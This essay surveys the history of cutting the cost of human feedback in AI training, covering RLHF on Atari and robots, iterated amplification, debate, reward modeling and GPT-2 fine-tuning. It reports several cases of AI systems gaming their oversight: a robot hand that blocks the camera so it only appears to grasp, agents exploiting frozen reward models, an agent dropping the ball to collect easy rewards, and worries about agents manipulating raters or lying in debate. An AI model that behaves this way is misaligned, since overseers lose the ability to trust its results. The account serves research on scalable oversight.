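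The bandit result doesn't carry over to Pong because a bandit's arms are all available from the first round, while an agent learning Pong can't ask for feedback on good play until it can produce some. Krueger and colleagues had suggested exploring first and asking later, but that doesn't solve the problem because an agent needs some reward to get good enough to explore the rest of the game.

The researchers compromised by asking often at first and less often later. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. In Atari, 500 of the 5,500 did, and after T steps of training the system requested labels at a rate roughly proportional to

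5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

A run lasted 50 million steps, so by this formula the labeling rate at the end was one eleventh of the rate at the start, and about a quarter of the remaining 5,000 labels arrived in the second half. Since a run took about a day, the contractors would have had to answer some 870 questions an hour at first, close to the most one person can manage, and about 80 an hour at the end.

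The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that recent ones would have enough influence as the agent's behaviour changed. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it had stopped using the first 2,500, so almost half had become obsolete within a day. Christiano had described this staleness in "Efficient feedback".

### How much less feedback

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. It also reports that a learned reward model reduces "interaction complexity" by a factor of roughly 1,000, which would suggest 0.1%. The abstract on the conference's website and DeepMind's post both give about 0.1%.

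For Atari, the lengths of the clips and the runs are in the appendix, so the share is easy to check. Each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%. This fits "less than 1%", but is five times as much as 0.1%. The factor depends on what counts as a unit of feedback:

| What is counted | Agent's run | Human feedback | Ratio |
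|---|---|---|---|
| Steps played and steps shown | 50,000,000 | 275,000 | 182 |
| Hours of play and hours of work | 926 | About 5 | About 185 |
| 25-step clips and comparisons | 2,000,000 | 5,500 | 364 |
| Steps and comparisons | 50,000,000 | 5,500 | 9,091 |

Three orders of magnitude is within this range, but no row of the table gives exactly 1,000, and the paper doesn't show how the researchers got that figure. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes, or about 1% of the robot's 70 hours.

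The hours of human time matter most to anyone paying for the labels. A person would need 23 weeks to watch the Atari run, which is as long as DQN's training on a single game. Labeling took five hours, a saving of a little more than two orders of magnitude. The researchers had called for "several" orders of magnitude, but the smaller saving was enough at the prices they paid.

### $25 of computing and $36 of labour

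The researchers worked out those prices in a footnote to the version of the paper posted online. They rented a machine with 16 processors and a graphics card for about $700 a month. An Atari run took about a day, so the computing cost about $25. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Since the two amounts were comparable, the researchers concluded that they were "already hitting diminishing returns" on further reductions in labels.

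The conference proceedings version includes the reduction of three orders of magnitude but not the prices or the conclusion about diminishing returns. Someone who read only that version would learn that far fewer labels were needed, and might reasonably assume that the next step was to reduce the number further.

In the cost formula, N·e is $25 and F·h is $36, for a total of $61. At the same wage, a person who watched all 926 hours would earn about $6,700, so the reward model reduced the total by a factor of about 110. If the labels had then become free, the total would have dropped to $25, a further reduction by a factor of only 2.4. A method that needed half as many labels would have saved $18 per run.

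A single label cost about 0.7 cents, as much as the computing for 14,500 steps. That is 16 minutes of play, or roughly a handful of Atari games. In his score from the year before, Christiano had counted each label as equal to 1,000 episodes. That score was meant for judgements of whole episodes, but the comparison still shows how much cheaper a label can be when the question is easier. By mid-2017, the price of labels was no longer a good reason to avoid human feedback for tasks like these.

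### What the price leaves out

The $36 covers only the seconds people spent answering. It doesn't include finding the contractors, the five minutes they spent playing each game, or the time they waited for new clips. Because labels have to arrive throughout training, someone must be available all day. Paying one person the minimum wage for 24 hours would cost $174, nearly five times as much as the five hours of answers. The contractors instead signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, but this made the pace of labeling uneven, which may have made their labels less useful.

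The experiments suggest that the availability of labelers was a bigger problem than their wages. In two robotics tasks, an author gave the feedback because time was short. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, whereas the researchers averaged the synthetic results over five runs for the robotics tasks and three for Atari. They also used synthetic labels to test changes to the method, such as choosing clips at random or collecting labels only at the start. Human labels for all 15 tasks came to 44,100 answers, or about 44 hours of work and $320 at the minimum wage. Repeating the human runs as often as the synthetic ones would have added only about $720.

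Repeats matter because reinforcement learning is unreliable. Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes a side project to reproduce the experiments, which took eight months and about $850 of computing. Settings that had seemed to work on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, succeeded only one time in three. For a couple of months, training runs failed even though the reward model predicted choices accurately, because Rahtz's program incorrectly scaled the predicted rewards and the images it fed to the reward model. A developer who relies on people for labels also has to pay for the labels used in failed runs.

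The cost of the labels also depends on who can judge the task. If the five hours had required a specialist at $100 an hour, the labels would have cost $500, or 20 times as much as the computing, and halving their number would have been well worth the effort. The time each judgment takes has an even larger effect. Five thousand careful inspections of a cleaned office, at two hours each, would take 10,000 hours and cost $72,500 at the minimum wage. The researchers limited their conclusion to non-expert feedback, which they collected on clips in which anyone can see what happened within two seconds. Leike, Martic and Legg still thought that several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips were too many for real-world problems.

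A low price also doesn't help if the evaluators are mistaken. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators approved, and the reward model learned to reward the trick. More labels from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. In the earlier calculation about hidden messes, this corresponds to raising d, the chance that an evaluator notices. The researchers could make this fix because they knew what a successful grasp looks like and could see that this wasn't one.

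## Iterated amplification and debate, 2018: judgements too hard for one person

When OpenAI's evaluators approved of a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, the researchers could fix the experiment because they knew what a real grasp looks like. In 2018 some of the same people turned to tasks for which nobody has that kind of knowledge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a person train an AI with help from copies of that AI. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Both methods still rely on a person's decisions, but they start from the worry that an unaided person would give wrong labels, no matter how many labels a developer could pay for.

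### Three kinds of training signal

A training signal is the information a learning algorithm uses to improve, such as labels or rewards. Christiano and colleagues sorted tasks by where this signal can come from. It is algorithmic if a program can compute it, as with the winner of a game of Go, and human if a person has to demonstrate the task or judge the result. A task is beyond human scale if a person can neither do it nor take in enough information to judge how well an agent did it. The paper gives an example of each for supervised learning and for reinforcement learning:

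| | Algorithmic | Human | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

Most machine learning at the time used either human labels, as in image classification, or a reward that a programmer had written, as in games. Researchers were only beginning to explore reinforcement learning from human judgements, and there seemed to be no general method for the tasks in the last column. Christiano and colleagues also wrote that "most useful tasks don't have an algorithmic training signal", but they offered no survey to support this. If programs could check most useful work, the price and the limits of human judgement would matter far less.

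Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. An AI that imitates human planners will repeat their mistakes, and one that learns from how such systems turn out has to wait ten years for each new example. The developer could instead use a proxy that is quick to measure, such as reported user satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warned that an agent trained hard on such a proxy may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

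In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argued that such cases should become more common, because AI progress lets AI systems do harder tasks but doesn't raise the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate. If that is right, cheaper labels help only with tasks that people can reliably evaluate.

### A person with several copies of the model

Iterated amplification builds on the alternation of amplification and distillation that Christiano had sketched in ALBA. H is a human expert and X is the model in training. Amplifyᴴ(X) is the combination of H with several copies of X, working together on one problem. In the 2018 experiments the problems are questions. H splits a question Q into subquestions Q₁ to Qₖ, X answers each of them, and H uses the answers to work out a reply to Q:

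Amplifyᴴ(X)(Q) = H(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ), where Aᵢ = X(Qᵢ)

X then learns from this combination as it would otherwise have learned from H alone. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The system draws a question and answers it with Amplifyᴴ(X), recording every subquestion H asks and the final answer.
2. A second model, H′, trains on these records to predict what H would do.
3. The system draws many more questions and answers them with H′ in H's place.
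4. X trains by supervised learning on the questions and answers from step 3.

At first the model, X, answers at random, so the human, H, gets no help and can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones for X, X learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. This works as long as H and several copies of X together answer a little better than X alone. Christiano and colleagues wrote that if ten copies together did 10% better than one, X would still have something useful to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, which suits tasks that a team of people could not easily divide up.

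Amplification is meant to make a judgement better than H could make alone. Christiano and colleagues added the predictor H′ for a different reason, "to reduce the burden on the human expert", which is the older concern about the price and coverage of human feedback. The reward model of 2017 predicted a person's verdict on a finished clip, whereas H′ predicts how a person would go about a problem. H′ also removes a trade-off in ALBA, where using an expert at every level would have made the scheme safer but far more expensive. H′ imitates the expert's way of working at every level, and the expert is needed only often enough to keep H′ accurate.

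Labels for H′ become outdated during training, because H′ has to predict how H responds to X's answers, and those answers keep changing. In the experiments, H returns a question mark when the answers are inconsistent or inconclusive, which must happen often while X's answers are still mostly guesses. Labels from that stage contain little information about how H combines good answers. H′ therefore needs new labels until training ends, so the expert has to stay available, as the contractors did in 2017.

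### One question, taken apart

The simplest of the five test tasks involves a permutation, a rule that sends each element of a set to one element, with no two going to the same place. X must say where an element ends up after the rule has acted a given number of times. Here is an invented permutation of eight elements:

1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 3 → 6 → 5 → 1

Suppose the question is where element 1 ends up after five steps. H's method is to halve the number of steps:

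1. H asks X where 1 ends up after two steps, and X answers 7.
2. H asks X where 7 ends up after two steps, and X answers 8.
3. One step is left over, so H looks up where 8 goes next and finds 3.
4. H answers 3.

Christiano and colleagues called the lookup a primitive question, one answered correctly from the data instead of by X. H can handle two or three steps with lookups alone, so X learns these first. H can then use X's answers to handle four to seven steps, then eight to 15, and so on up to the 63 steps in the experiments.

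H never looks at the whole permutation, which had up to 64 elements in the experiments. The same approach could let a person supervise work on a document too long for them to read. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of asking for the largest risks in a hundred-page design. The person would split this into questions about smaller and smaller parts of the design, until each question depended on an isolated fact. X takes in all the material at once. After training, it answers in a single pass and may use a completely different method from H's.

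### Thousands of decompositions, millions of answers

In each of the other four tasks, a short rule also turns a hard question into easier ones. The last column shows how many times the system called on H during training.

| Task | Question for X | H's rule, simplified | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after k steps? | Halve the number of steps | 7,000 |
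| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable that depends on other variables? | Look up its definition, then ask for the values in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
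| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first point on the way, ask how far it is from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Even ten million would be more than 400 times the number of calls for the shortest-path task and nearly 1,700 times the number for expression evaluation. Amplification reached similar accuracy with at worst a modest slowdown.

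Suppose a person charging $50 an hour needed a minute for each call or each correct answer. The 24,000 calls for the shortest-path task would take 400 hours and cost $20,000. Ten million correct answers would take 83 working years of 2,000 hours and cost $8.3 million. The number of calls is only about four times the 5,500 comparisons used to train an agent to play an Atari game in 2017. At the speed of the contractors who made those comparisons, 24,000 calls would take about 22 hours. The total cost therefore depends heavily on h, the price of a decomposition, which the experiments could not measure.

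No person took part in the experiments, and a hand-written algorithm played H in all five tasks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments also didn't show whether a model could learn such decompositions from people. The counts are for H′ imitating a short program that doesn't tire or make mistakes and always splits the same question by the same rule. Two planners asked to compare transit systems, by contrast, would probably start with different subquestions.

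Reducing the number of human labels also requires more computation. To produce one training answer for X, the system runs X and H′ between three and ten times each. It then uses each answer about ten times in training, so producing an answer takes about as much computation as learning from it, and the total computation per question roughly doubles. This is worthwhile when a label takes a minute of a person's time and a run of the model costs a fraction of a cent.

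Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls to the human expert, H, since predicting a person might require a high-quality language model. They still thought decompositions would be easier to learn than whole tasks, because splitting a problem with help from the model, X, is strictly easier than solving it without X. This is plausible but doesn't quite follow. A step can be easy for an expert but hard to imitate if it draws on years of experience that the record doesn't show. The rule about halving the number of steps is easy to imitate because it uses only arithmetic.

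### What the toy tasks left out

In the transit example, H might ask X to compare the usefulness, cost and risks of the two designs. X could split the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and estimate construction costs from comparable projects. Someone then has to weigh a faster journey for commuters against the damage to a neighbourhood. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn such value judgements from H while learning the task. The toy tasks involved no value judgements, because each question had one correct answer and the rule for combining the parts was fixed.

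Small errors can also build up from level to level. A question about four to seven steps needs two correct answers from X about two or three steps. If X gets 99% of those right and its errors are independent, about 98% of the training answers at the next level are right. If X exactly matched the accuracy of its training answers at each level, the share would fall to 96% for eight to 15 steps, 92% for 16 to 31 and 85% for 32 to 63. In the experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next. Errors would probably be more common in answers to a transit planner's subquestions, and there would be no answer key to check them against.

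Christiano and colleagues listed two further simplifications. First, X learned to imitate the combination's answers, but in many important applications they expected to learn a reward from the combination and train X on that reward. Second, they had a suitable supply of questions from the start. In a realistic project, the designer would have to make sure that X practises both the questions people care about and every kind of subquestion H might ask.

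### Debate and the single verdict

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried to get more out of one human judgement. Two AI agents give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each agent for exposing the other's mistakes. In amplification, H chooses subquestions and combines the answers, which takes several decisions per question. In debate, the judge makes one choice between two options, much like the comparisons of 2017.

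One of the paper's examples is choosing where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only the consideration on which the agents think the choice depends, and doesn't have to know anything about passports beforehand or compare every destination in the world. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the main difference between debate and their own method, amplification, is that in a debate an agent trained to defend one side answers each subquestion, rather than an independent copy of X.

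Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported the idea with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory it takes to solve a problem. They modelled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If a single agent presents an answer with an argument for it, such a judge can settle the questions in the class NP. An example is whether some route through 50 cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, since the agent can show the route and the judge can add up the distances. With a debate between two perfect players, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is widely believed to be much larger. It includes questions with alternating choices, of the form

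∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … ∀xₙ φ(x₁, …, xₙ)

This means that there is a choice of x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃, and so on, that makes the statement φ true. Whether a player can force a win in a board game has this form, because the winning plan must work against every reply. With 20 choices between two options each, there are more than a million combinations. In a debate, the agent who says the statement is true picks x₁, x₃ and the other odd-numbered values, and its opponent picks the rest. The judge then checks φ only for the combination they picked. If both agents play perfectly, the result is the answer to the whole question.

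The analogy depends on perfect play and on a judge who gets the final check right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei conjectured that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If judges tend to prefer the more confident speaker, or lose patience before a refutation is fully explained, training will reward persuasion and the extra rounds won't help.

The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier, again not a human, and it could see only a few of each image's 784 pixels. Two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the classifier, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. A search algorithm chose their moves. When the classifier saw six pixels, less than 1% of the image, its accuracy was 59.4% if the pixels were random and 88.9% if they came from a debate. With four pixels, accuracy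 was 48.2% if they were random and 85.2% if they came from a debate.

The agents could only choose which real pixels to reveal, though, while an agent that writes sentences can lie, for example by inventing a fact about passports. The classifier also could not be swayed by eloquence, as a person can. The experiment supports the idea that competition selects useful evidence, but it does not test the conjecture about lying to people.

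Debate may make a judgement easier, but judging still takes a lot of time. If a judge needs ten minutes to read an exchange, 5,500 verdicts take about 917 hours, compared with five hours for the Atari clips. A developer could train a model to predict the verdicts, as in 2017. That saves human time but brings back the risk that the agents find arguments that the model predicts will win but that would not have convinced a person.

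### An overseer ten times as expensive as its agent

Both methods produce an overseer that costs much more to run than the agent it trains. Christiano had discussed such overseers in two earlier blog posts on reward engineering, the task of designing rewards so that an agent that earns them also behaves well. He later republished the posts in a series on iterated amplification, and the comments there contain a more direct argument about cost than any of the papers.

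The posts assume an overseer smarter than the agent, which seems odd in a field that worries about AI smarter than people. Rohin Shah, who summarised one of them in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, explained that a person with AI tools might be smarter than the AI in training, even if the person alone is not. He also noted that rewarding every action uses the overseer's time very inefficiently, and that semi-supervised learning might fix this.

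Even an overseer smarter than the agent may not be able to give a correct label. Christiano's example is an agent that has to paint an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needs to look at only one picture, but to rule out copying, the overseer has to consider every picture the agent could have used. The overseer can easily catch the copy if it can see which pictures the agent looked at, but there may be no such trace if the agent memorised the original during training. Christiano therefore wanted an overseer that knows everything relevant the agent knows, which raises the cost of the overseer further.

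In the comments, Wei Dai asked why an overseer that takes so many resources to run would not put the method at a disadvantage, since other developers could train on rewards that take almost none to compute. Christiano replied that the overseer's use of resources is acceptable only if it makes few enough evaluations. If each evaluation takes ten times the resources of running the policy once, the overseer must evaluate less than a tenth as often as the policy runs.

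ALBA's limit on the share of supervised rounds, ε ≤ c/s, is a tenth when s equals 10c. At that limit, supervision doubles the cost of training, much as producing the answers did in the 2018 experiments. But those experiments had an answer for every question, so they didn't test whether an agent can learn from rewards on only a tenth of its attempts.

Dai then asked whether Christiano had any intuition that semi-supervised reinforcement learning would be competitive with the standard kind. His doubt also concerned the computation an agent needs to evaluate possible actions. An agent trained on a simple reward can form an accurate internal model of that reward and use it to search through many actions. An agent whose overseer is ten times its size can hold only a rough model of the overseer, and consulting even that model takes more computation. If one check takes ten times as much computation,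 an agent with time for 1,000 checks of the simple reward can consider only 100 actions. Cheaper labels don't remove this handicap, because the agent still has to consult its model for every decision after training.

Dai also wondered why anyone would use reinforcement learning here, since the agent could imitate an amplified overseer's demonstrations of good behaviour, as X did in the experiments. Another commenter answered that, with limited computing power, finding an action the overseer approves of may be much easier than reproducing what the overseer would have done. Christiano agreed and said that the point was to be competitive. He did not see how a developer could stay competitive with supervised learning alone, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. He suggested that even a tenfold slowdown could be small compared with what a developer would lose by giving up reinforcement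 learning.

Shah raised a different objection, that a few evaluations might not contain enough information to identify the true reward. Christiano had argued in his early posts that labels only need to convey what the overseer prefers, since the agent can learn the rest from unlabelled experience. They disagree about how complicated those preferences are. A few thousand comparisons were enough for several Atari games, but the reward in an Atari game is simpler than one that includes predictions about a city's transport over decades.

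No experiment had answered Dai's question about competitiveness at the time. In a later discussion Christiano wrote that iterated amplification aims for an overhead of about 10%. At that level, an overseer ten times as expensive as the agent could evaluate only one attempt in 100. He thought this could work if most of what an agent has to learn is how to act in its environment, since it can learn that without a reward. He called it a big open question whether that is possible, and said the best implementation available then "would neither be competitive nor scalably aligned".

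## Reward modeling and the first language-model experiments, 2018–2019

In November 2018, a month after the paper on iterated amplification, Leike and colleagues published a research agenda built around the reward model. In 2017, a reward model trained on a few thousand human choices had supplied the rewards for 50 million steps of play. Leike and colleagues wanted to use the same method for any task a person can judge, and they listed the amount of feedback as the first challenge. Experiments published the same month tested several ways to reduce the number of labels needed on Atari games, and in 2019 OpenAI applied the method to a language model.

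### Agents that help to judge other agents

With reward modeling, the agenda's name for the 2017 method, the user doesn't have to work out which actions led to a good result. Imitation, the main alternative, needs demonstrations from people who can do the task well. Leike and colleagues thought these demonstrations might cost much more than feedback from non-experts, but they didn't know which method would need more data.

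The agenda proposes recursive reward modeling for results that a person can't judge unaided. The user trains a first agent, A₁, with ordinary reward modeling. A₁ then helps the user judge A₂, which helps with A₃, and so on. One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Scoring a novel means reading all of it, but other agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The user trains these assistants with reward modeling too, since each has an easier task than writing a novel. Leike and colleagues described the scheme as a form of iterated amplification in which the person judges outcomes and doesn't have to demonstrate any reasoning.

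As an invented example, suppose a novel takes ten hours to read, so 1,000 scores take 10,000 hours. If four assistants cut the time per score to half an hour, the scores take 500 hours. Training each assistant on 1,000 five-minute judgements adds 333 hours, bringing the total to 833 hours, about a twelfth of the original. But five minutes is optimistic, because nobody can judge whether a plot summary is right without knowing the plot. The assistants would have to be trained on single chapters, or with the help of other assistants.

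The user also has to think of everything that matters. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, the author agent may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues suggested that another agent could look for such gaps, but left open whether mistakes at one level would grow at the next.

### Which remedies were supposed to save labels

With unlimited data from the right situations, a large enough model could learn the correct reward, if necessary by memorising it. Leike and colleagues did not know whether a realistic budget would buy enough data, and gave no estimate of how many labels an agent would need. They thought the answer depended on how well reward models generalise. An agent that is effective in the real world may already have learned concepts such as cooperation and fairness, in which case the labels only have to identify them. But neural networks sometimes make mistakes that no person would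 make, so even a large number of labels might not be enough.

Six of the ten approaches in the agenda were meant to help with the amount of feedback. People could give feedback in ordinary language, which conveys more per minute than a choice between two clips. They could also judge different aspects of the work separately, such as a novel's plot and its spelling, so that each judgement trains the part of the agent responsible. The learner could request feedback on the cases where its predictions are least certain, or have built-in assumptions that help it generalise. It could also learn from existing films and books. Leike and colleagues estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours in all, would cost $50 million, at $10 an hour and ten hours of work per hour of film. That is five million hours of labour, a million times as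 many as contractors spent on one Atari game in 2017. But annotators would have to do the work only once, and any number of models could use the result.

The remaining approach is to give feedback throughout training. Leike and colleagues warned that this could be "prohibitively expensive" unless the agent helped decide when feedback was needed.

Some of the agenda's other remedies would require more labels. In adversarial training, for example, agents search for weaknesses in the reward model and the user reviews what they find. Leike and colleagues conceded that even if this stopped agents from exploiting the reward model, it might need more data than anyone could practically collect. They presented all ten approaches as directions to explore and did not claim that any would be enough.

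### Nine Atari games and an expert's recordings

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Borja Ibarz and five colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI tried to learn more from each hour of human time. A person comparing clips conveys only a few hundred bits an hour, and the clips are uninformative if the agent never reaches interesting parts of the game. So the researchers added 12 to 84 minutes of recorded play by an expert game tester for each of nine games. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model, much as in 2017, with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons. At the 750 labels an hour that the researchers assumed, the comparisons would take between 1.5 and 9 hours.

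With about 1,000 comparisons, the agent already beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The recordings helped most in games where an untrained agent rarely stumbles on a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress with comparisons alone. In Qbert, it did better with recordings and 1,133 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone, and the human time fell from about nine hours to three. Ibarz and colleagues reported that recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Recordings made the agent worse in Enduro, where the tester had played rather badly.

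Recordings also stay useful for longer than comparisons. The tester had made these for an earlier project, and every run of the new one used them. To see whether a reward model could be reused in the same way, the researchers froze some that had worked well and trained new agents on them from scratch. This did not clearly beat training the reward model and agent together in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed. People who are still labelling can penalize such tricks as they appear. In these games, developers therefore could not simply pay for one set of comparisons and share the cost among later agents.

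Several other ideas for saving labels helped little or not at all. Choosing clips by how much several reward models disagreed was no better than choosing at random. A leading technique for learning from unlabelled images made training less stable and hardly reduced the number of labels needed. Starting the reward model from a network already trained to recognise small photographs helped slightly in a few games. Christiano had expected active and semi-supervised learning to greatly reduce the number of labels needed. These results count against that expectation for the methods of 2018, though the researchers suspected that Atari's graphics might have been part of the problem.

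A program supplied most of the labels. Contractors labelled only one run of each of the two longest schedules, and they got 5% to 10% of their answers wrong. These errors mattered little in most games. But in Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

### Labels for a model that can already write

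The Atari agents had to learn from scratch what a ball looks like. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, Amodei and Irving, instead started from GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). OpenAI had trained this language model to predict the next piece of text on web pages. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human labels.

Freelancers hired through the company Scale AI read a passage and picked the best of four continuations. With four options instead of two, people get more use out of the time they spend reading the passage. The reward model r, which also started from GPT-2, learned to predict their picks. It gives continuation b the probability

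P(b) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))

which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options. Reinforcement learning then trained a copy of GPT-2 on the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original GPT-2 continues passage x with text y, π(y|x) is the same probability for the model in training, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original. Under this reward, the best possible policy is

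π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

so training makes some of the things GPT-2 could already write more likely and others less likely. Suppose GPT-2 continues a story cheerfully 10% of the time and neutrally 90% of the time, and the reward model gives these continuations 2 points and 0. If β is 1, the best policy is cheerful 45% of the time, and if β is 0.5, 86% of the time.

Human labels are needed only to train the reward model r, because the pretrained language model ρ already supplies spelling, grammar and knowledge of how people talk. In the style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only how happy or how vividly descriptive a continuation was, and relied on the penalty for departing from ρ to keep the text coherent and on topic. Christiano had described this division of labour in his early posts.

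Five thousand labels were enough for each style. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness, and models trained on 20,000 labels did no better. The Atari agents of 2017 had needed about as many labels to learn one game. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that style needs little data because pretrained models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples, as earlier work had found. This is consistent with the hope that labels could identify concepts a model already has, although happiness is a much simpler concept than fairness.

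Matching a reward closely took more answers. In a test with a smaller model, a program that scored product reviews stood in for the human labellers. The model needed between 20,000 and 60,000 answers from the program to do nearly as well as a model trained directly on the program's scores.

### Sixty thousand labels for copied sentences

Training models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts took 60,000 labels for each task, and the models learned mostly to copy. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. They liked the output of a simple program that returned the first three sentences even better.

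OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labellers preferred summaries from a model that copied sentences from the source text to summaries written by humans, but the researchers thought the human summaries captured the overall message better. The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with eight from a model trained on human summaries. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers also rejected the human summaries. The researchers concluded that some labellers were checking mainly for copied sentences because this let them work quickly.

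A Reddit post of the maximum length and four summaries come to roughly 600 words, which take almost two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At that pace, 60,000 labels take 2,400 hours. If spotting a copied sentence takes 20 seconds, the same number of labels takes about 333 hours. That is about a seventh of the time, but the labels are now a proxy for what the researchers wanted to know.

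Ziegler and colleagues found that choosing the best of four texts was ambiguous even for conscientious judges. Two members of the team agreed about 60% of the time, but a team member and a hired labeller agreed only about 40% of the time. Random picks would agree 25% of the time. Averaging more labels reduces random disagreement, but it can't remove a habit that many labellers share. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two people may accept each other's criticisms even if they would rank the summaries differently.

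The researchers also compared two ways of collecting labels. In offline collection, people judged only texts by the original GPT-2. In online collection, they judged the current model's texts throughout training. For style, both worked equally well. For summaries, labellers preferred the online model's output in 64% of cases for Reddit and 65% for news, according to the paper's results table, though its introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues cautioned that another comparison favouring online collection, based on an automatic measure, might be largely noise, because repeating runs with human labels was expensive. The effect of extra labels was also unclear. On Reddit posts, the model trained with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

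Online collection required Scale to return labels within about half an hour, and the researchers often found bad labels only after the reward model had learned from them. A bug in any part of the system could also ruin the whole run. One night, while the researchers were asleep, an error reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that labellers had been told to rate lowest. The labellers had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues planned to switch to collecting labels in large batches and training between batches, which would give reviewers time to check the labels.

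*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* expected the total number of labels to stay low because "human data is expensive", but attributed its mixed results mainly to poor data quality. Quality control adds to the expense. Scale tested its freelancers with questions that had known answers and discarded the work of those who did badly. The reported label counts leave out the test answers and discarded labels, which in a short labeling run can easily outnumber the labels used.

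### How good a judge has to be

Seven months before these results, Irving and Askell had argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that researchers should study human judges as carefully as they study machines. They called people "slow and expensive relative to computers on many tasks", and proposed that machines learn facts about the world from books and the internet, so that people would only need to help separate good patterns from bad ones.

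They worried more about whether the answers would be right. They suspected that debate between two AI agents works only if the judge is above some threshold of ability, and that with a weaker judge it makes errors worse, though they admitted this was only an intuition. Majority votes have a similar property. If 11 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time. In one of their informal trials with human debaters, a layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. In a later debate, judges could ask questions, and all of them identified the honest debater.

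Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could select and train unusually good judges, as others had done with forecasters. Better judges would raise the price of each label, and Irving and Askell didn't expect them to reduce the number of labels needed. More answers mean less noise, so a developer who doesn't know how many are enough should want many. Irving and Askell could not rule out a project with tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. Ten million interactions would take about 14,000 hours at five seconds each, the pace of the Atari contractors. At 15 minutes each, the lower end of what Irving and Askell allowed for judging a written debate, the same number would take 2.5 million hours.

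| Work | Labels | Human hours | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, per game | 1,133 to 6,800 | About 1.5 to 9, plus 0.2 to 1.4 of recorded play | Mostly a program, contractors in some runs; an expert made the recordings |
| Ziegler and colleagues, per style | 5,000 | Not reported | Freelancers |
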